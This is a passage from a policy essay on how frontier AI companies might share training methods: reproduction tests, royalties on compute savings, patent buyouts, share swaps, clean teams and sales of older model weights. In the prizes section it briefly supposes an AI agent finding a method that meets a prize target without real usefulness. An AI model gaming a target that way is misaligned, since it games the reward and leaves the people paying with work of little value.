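DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already pays for tests like this. In 2016 it told eight biology groups that their grants came with a shadow team of three to five scientists, who would visit the laboratory and try to reproduce its results. Raphael, Sheehan and Vora's *A controlled trial for reproducibility* puts the cost at 3 to 8 per cent of the programme's funds. DARPA requires the checkers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the people they check, according to *Efforts to enhance reproducibility in a human performance research project*. Some arrangements at AI companies would break that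 rule. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

An order to disclose should require working code as well as a description. In an experiment described in *The reliability of replications* (2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce a statistical study, some with the original code and others with only a description of the methods and results. With code, 95.7 per cent of the reproductions agreed with the original on the direction and statistical significance of the result, compared with 89.3 per cent without. Results matched to the second decimal place 76.9 per cent of the time with code and 48.1 per cent without. According to *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, reproducing AI research costs far more when the checkers have to rebuild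 a method themselves.

Even with the code, nearly a quarter of the attempts did not match exactly, so a failed test is weak evidence that a company cheated. Suppose one disclosure in five is incomplete. If the independent team reproduces 90 per cent of the complete disclosures and 30 per cent of the incomplete ones, 22 of every 100 tests will fail, and eight of those failures will be of complete disclosures. Making the company's engineers help the other team would be a reasonable response to a failure, and might also transfer some tacit knowledge, but a large fine would often punish a company that had disclosed everything.

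More seriously, a company could pass the test by disclosing last year's method in full while hiding this year's. Only inspectors who looked at its current work could catch that. A quick test on a small model would also reveal little about a method that works only on large ones.

Small tests could take days or weeks, fast enough to be useful. The Institute for Progress argues that AI could make it practical to check computational research on a much larger scale than people can. AI research is a good candidate, since nearly all of it happens on computers. But Fable 5 could not match the SDPO paper's results from its text, so for now officials could not assume that a method was incomplete just because an agent failed to reproduce it. Every test would also use compute that could otherwise go to research.

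### Paying a share of the savings

Inspection can help officials obtain a finished method, but it gives the company no reason to look for the next one. A royalty might provide one. The Soviet Union paid inventors of better industrial processes a percentage of the resulting savings, as the economist Michael Kremer notes in *Patent Buyouts* (1998).

Suppose several companies pool their training and spend $10 billion a year on compute. One of them discloses a method that produces the same models with 30 per cent less compute, which saves the pool $3 billion a year. A royalty of 20 per cent of the savings pays the inventor $0.6 billion, and the pool keeps the other $2.4 billion.

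The company should accept if the royalty is more than it could earn by keeping the method to itself. With 30 per cent less compute per model, the same chips can do about 43 per cent more training. If a company's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, a rival would need about three months to catch up by adding chips. If the secret brought in an extra $150 million a month during that time, the company would earn $0.45 billion from it, and the royalty would pay more.

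A three-month lead could be worth far more in an intelligence explosion. If the lead raised the company's chance of winning a trillion-dollar market by just one percentage point, secrecy would be worth $10 billion. That is about 17 times the royalty and more than three times the saving, so even a 100 per cent royalty would not be enough. Royalties on savings could therefore work in the run-up to an explosion, but a leading company that expected to win one would need a much larger payment or some other reason to share.

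The saving is also harder to measure than the example suggests. The pool would probably spend the full $10 billion on training better models rather than cut its budget to $7 billion. Without the method, those models would have cost about $14.3 billion, so the inventor could argue that it had saved the pool $4.3 billion and was owed $0.86 billion. The contract would need to specify in advance how to calculate the saving.

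The saving from one method can also depend on which others are in use. Suppose a second company discloses a method that also cuts compute by 30 per cent when used alone, but the two methods together cut it by only 40 per cent. Whichever method the pool adopts first appears to save $3 billion, and the other only $1 billion. Averaging over both orders would credit each company with a saving of $2 billion, for which it would receive $0.4 billion. With ten methods, there would be 1,024 combinations to test. If two methods work only together, each company can claim the whole saving, because the pool would save nothing without its method.

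Some methods become less useful as models grow. If the 30 per cent saving shrank to 5 per cent at full size, the royalty should be $0.1 billion. To measure this directly, the pool would have to train its largest model twice, with and without the method, and the extra run could cost more than the method saved. So the pool would have to estimate the saving from a series of smaller models, as companies already do when they plan a large run.

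The royalty should come from the pool's common budget. Otherwise a company could lose money by adopting a rival's method, as some could in the wartime rubber programme.

### Prizes and buyouts

A prize works best if the government knows exactly what it wants. It could offer $2 billion for the first method that halves the compute needed to train a particular kind of model, and pay only if the method passes a reproduction test. Companies would not need to agree on the value of each other's work. But officials cannot set a prize for an idea that nobody has thought of. An agent that could try thousands of methods might also find one that met the target but was not much use elsewhere.

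Kremer suggests a way to pay for inventions that officials did not foresee. Competitors would bid for a patent in an auction, and the government would use the bids to estimate its value. It would then offer the owner perhaps twice that amount, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their inventors. If the owner accepted, the government would normally make the invention free for everyone to use. It would instead sell a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder, to give competitors a reason to bid what they thought the patents were worth.

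The extra payment also helps when the inventor knows more than the bidders. Suppose a method could be worth anything up to $2 billion, with every value equally likely, and only its inventor knows the true figure. Without the extra payment, bidders assume the inventor will accept only if they have bid too much, and the market collapses. If the government doubles the winning bid, bidders can safely offer $1 billion, and the inventor will always accept the resulting $2 billion. Kremer warns that this works less well if a few inventions are worth far more than the rest, which may be true of AI methods.

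France did something similar in 1839, when it gave Louis Daguerre and a partner pensions in exchange for his method of photography. Daguerre had failed to find a private buyer for the detailed instructions. Within months, translators had put his manual into a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the chemistry and lenses.

AI secrets would be harder to auction than patents. Bidders can read a patent without gaining the right to use it, but a company that had read a rival's training method would already have most of what it was bidding for. The auctioneer could show bidders only the results of a reproduction test, but they would then have little idea how well the method would fit their own systems. The random sales would be awkward too, because the inventor would still know a method that now belonged to a competitor. With only a handful of frontier companies, bidders could easily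 collude. Kremer proposes basing the offer on the third-highest bid to make this harder, but that may not help much with four or five bidders.

A company might also doubt that the government would pay. In 1802 South Carolina agreed to buy the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had Whitney arrested, although the legislature reversed its decision in 1804. An AI company would be wise to insist that the government deposit the money with a third party before the company disclosed anything.

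With the money and rules in place, an auction could take a few weeks. But if AI systems were producing useful methods every day, the government could not hold an auction for each one. It would have to buy methods in bundles, and companies would be tempted to include trivial ones.

### Settling the price later

The companies could share their methods immediately and negotiate payment afterwards, perhaps before an arbitrator, as pesticide companies do. An inventor might receive $200 million when another team reproduced its method, and more a year later if the pool had used it widely. By then, everyone would know more about the method's value.

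The inventor could try to raise the final price by overusing the method. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* studies a similar problem in medicine, where an inventor might boost a drug's sales to get a larger payment, and finds that governments can still often use sales as a guide. In an AI pool, independent assessors could ignore the inventor's own use of the method and count only the other companies' use. The members would still have to pay into a fund at the start, because whoever won an intelligence explosion might be impossible to sue.

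Exchanging shares would avoid the need to price each method. Suppose disclosing a method would cost the leading company's owners $4 billion and make a rival worth $10 billion more. The leader's owners would normally refuse. If the owners of the two companies had already exchanged 30 per cent of their shares, the leader's owners would lose $2.8 billion on the shares they had kept and gain $3 billion on their shares in the rival, for a net gain of $200 million. With an exchange of 20 per cent, they would have a net loss of $1.2 billion.

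Agreeing on the exchange could take months, but it would then cover every later discovery, which is useful when AI makes discoveries faster than people can negotiate over them. The exchange would also weaken competition, because owners who hold a third of a rival have less to gain from beating it. It would offer little incentive to a leading company that wanted control more than money.

### Limiting who sees the secrets

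Each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each person has one chance in a thousand of leaking it during a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with 50 people and 86 per cent with 2,000. A pool that gave everyone access to everything would soon expose each secret to 2,000 people.

The companies could give their secrets to a neutral body, which would pass on only what an agreed rule allowed. The body could warn a company that a rival had already tried an experiment and failed, or test whether methods from two companies worked well together. Thurnherr recommends that government AI safety institutes share evaluation standards freely with allied institutes, consider sharing early safety research case by case, and normally withhold model weights and algorithmic secrets. A body for pooling research would have to pass on some of what Thurnherr would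 withhold, or it would add little to what companies already exchange.

Such a body would need staff who understood frontier research, and the companies employ most such people. It would also be an obvious target for spies. Felstead thinks direct contact between companies is better for the hands-on exchange of expertise, which a body that only forwards documents could not provide.

Companies planning a merger have a similar problem, because they compete until the deal closes and might keep competing if it fails. They often use a "clean team", a small group that can see both companies' sensitive information but reports only summaries to managers. An AI clean team could read two companies' code and recommend which methods to transfer. Its members could not go straight back to their old jobs afterwards, so each company might lose several good researchers for months. AI companies have discussed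 similar rules for evaluators. Reuters reported one proposal that would stop anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

AI agents might eventually make better clean teams than people. An agent could read both companies' code and answer a few approved questions, and then the companies could delete that copy of the agent and everything it had learned. They would need to trust the model and the computers it ran on. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) that the government speed up work on technology that helps parties who distrust each other verify their agreements. That technology would have to be ready before an intelligence explosion, since nobody could develop and check it in a few weeks.

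The companies could start by sharing safety research, where they have less to lose. Amodei argues that competitors can adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them. Felstead suggests that companies exchange reports of accidents and near misses, and share compute for safety work so that smaller companies do not neglect it. These steps could begin immediately and would be valuable even if the companies never shared anything else. But Thurnherr points out that safer systems are often more reliable, and that tests for dangerous abilities can reveal how to bring them out. Some safety findings would therefore need the same protection as capability research.

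### Selling older models and delaying disclosure

A leading company may be more willing to share if it can keep its newest work. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought suggests that the leader should have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. Effective compute takes better methods into account, so if a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

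If the leader's best model took 100 units of effective compute, the leader would have to sell rivals models that took up to 10. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, rivals could buy models about a year behind the best. If progress became ten times faster, the same rule would let them buy models only about five weeks behind. With a fixed delay, faster progress would instead increase the leader's advantage in effective compute. At the faster pace, a company that could wait three months before sharing would be about 300 times ahead by the time it had to share.

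A rule based on effective compute therefore adjusts itself to an intelligence explosion, but a company could get around it. If the leader went straight from a model of 5 units to one of 100, it would have nothing newer than the small model to sell. Officials could ask for a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through the large training run, but an unfinished model would probably perform worse than one designed for that amount of compute. Somebody would also have to check the company's figures, since effective compute depends on how much its secret methods help. Forethought's short proposal does not set a price, and a leader free to choose one could defeat the rule by charging too much.

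Selling weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from. If a thief had a 10 per cent chance of success at each company, sharing a model with four others would raise the overall chance from 10 to 41 per cent. Forethought also suggests that the leader could offer cheap internet access to models nearly as good as its best. That would keep the weights in one place, but the leader might learn from its rivals' questions what they were working on, and could cut off their access.

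Either arrangement could work within days of the rule coming into force, if the buyers had enough chips. Both would transfer models instead of methods, but that difference will matter less as models do more of the research. A rival that bought the weights of a model good at AI research could use it to rediscover many of the methods used to build it. The sale would then do more to keep rivals in the race, but it would also spread a dangerous system to more companies.

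Governments could treat methods similarly, giving a company exclusive use of each one until its lead reached an agreed size. The company would get some reward for its discovery but couldn't build an unlimited advantage. Without good measurements of every company's progress, however, there would be constant arguments about when exclusive use had ended.

### Keeping separate teams

Companies in a pool can share what they know and still compete over what to try next. Suppose three companies start with the same code and each receives 20 per cent of the pool's compute. They work separately for six weeks and then disclose their results, which an independent team tests. The best ideas go into a joint training run, which uses the remaining 40 per cent, and the company that contributed most gets extra compute in the next round.

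This resembles the compromise in Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, where a week of separate work before sharing preserved most of the variety. Thurnherr gives another reason to keep some duplication. If everybody follows the same research plan, a field can become a "monoculture". Forethought notes that teams inside a single project might still race each other, so the pool would also have to reward safety work and set the overall pace.

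Keeping teams separate would also let researchers stay with colleagues they trusted, at companies they had chosen, without having to move to a guarded site. They would still need security clearances to see the most sensitive shared work, and these often take months, so officials would have to start the process early. Each company could store its own unfinished research and send only results to the pool, which would leave less for a spy to steal in one place.

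Money might keep some people who would otherwise leave. If a company gave 5 per cent of its $0.6 billion royalty to the 20 people who developed the method, they would receive an average of $1.5 million. But researchers who already have tens of millions may care more about what the government does with their work. Written limits on military and surveillance uses could be a better way to keep them, and the government could offer these limits on the first day.

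As AI takes over more of the research, resignations will slow the work less, but the few people still supervising it will be harder to replace. Running separate teams will also become easier, since a company could create another thousand AI researchers by copying a model. But copies of the same model might all favour the same ideas, which would be a reason to let each company in a pool keep developing its own model if the aim is variety.
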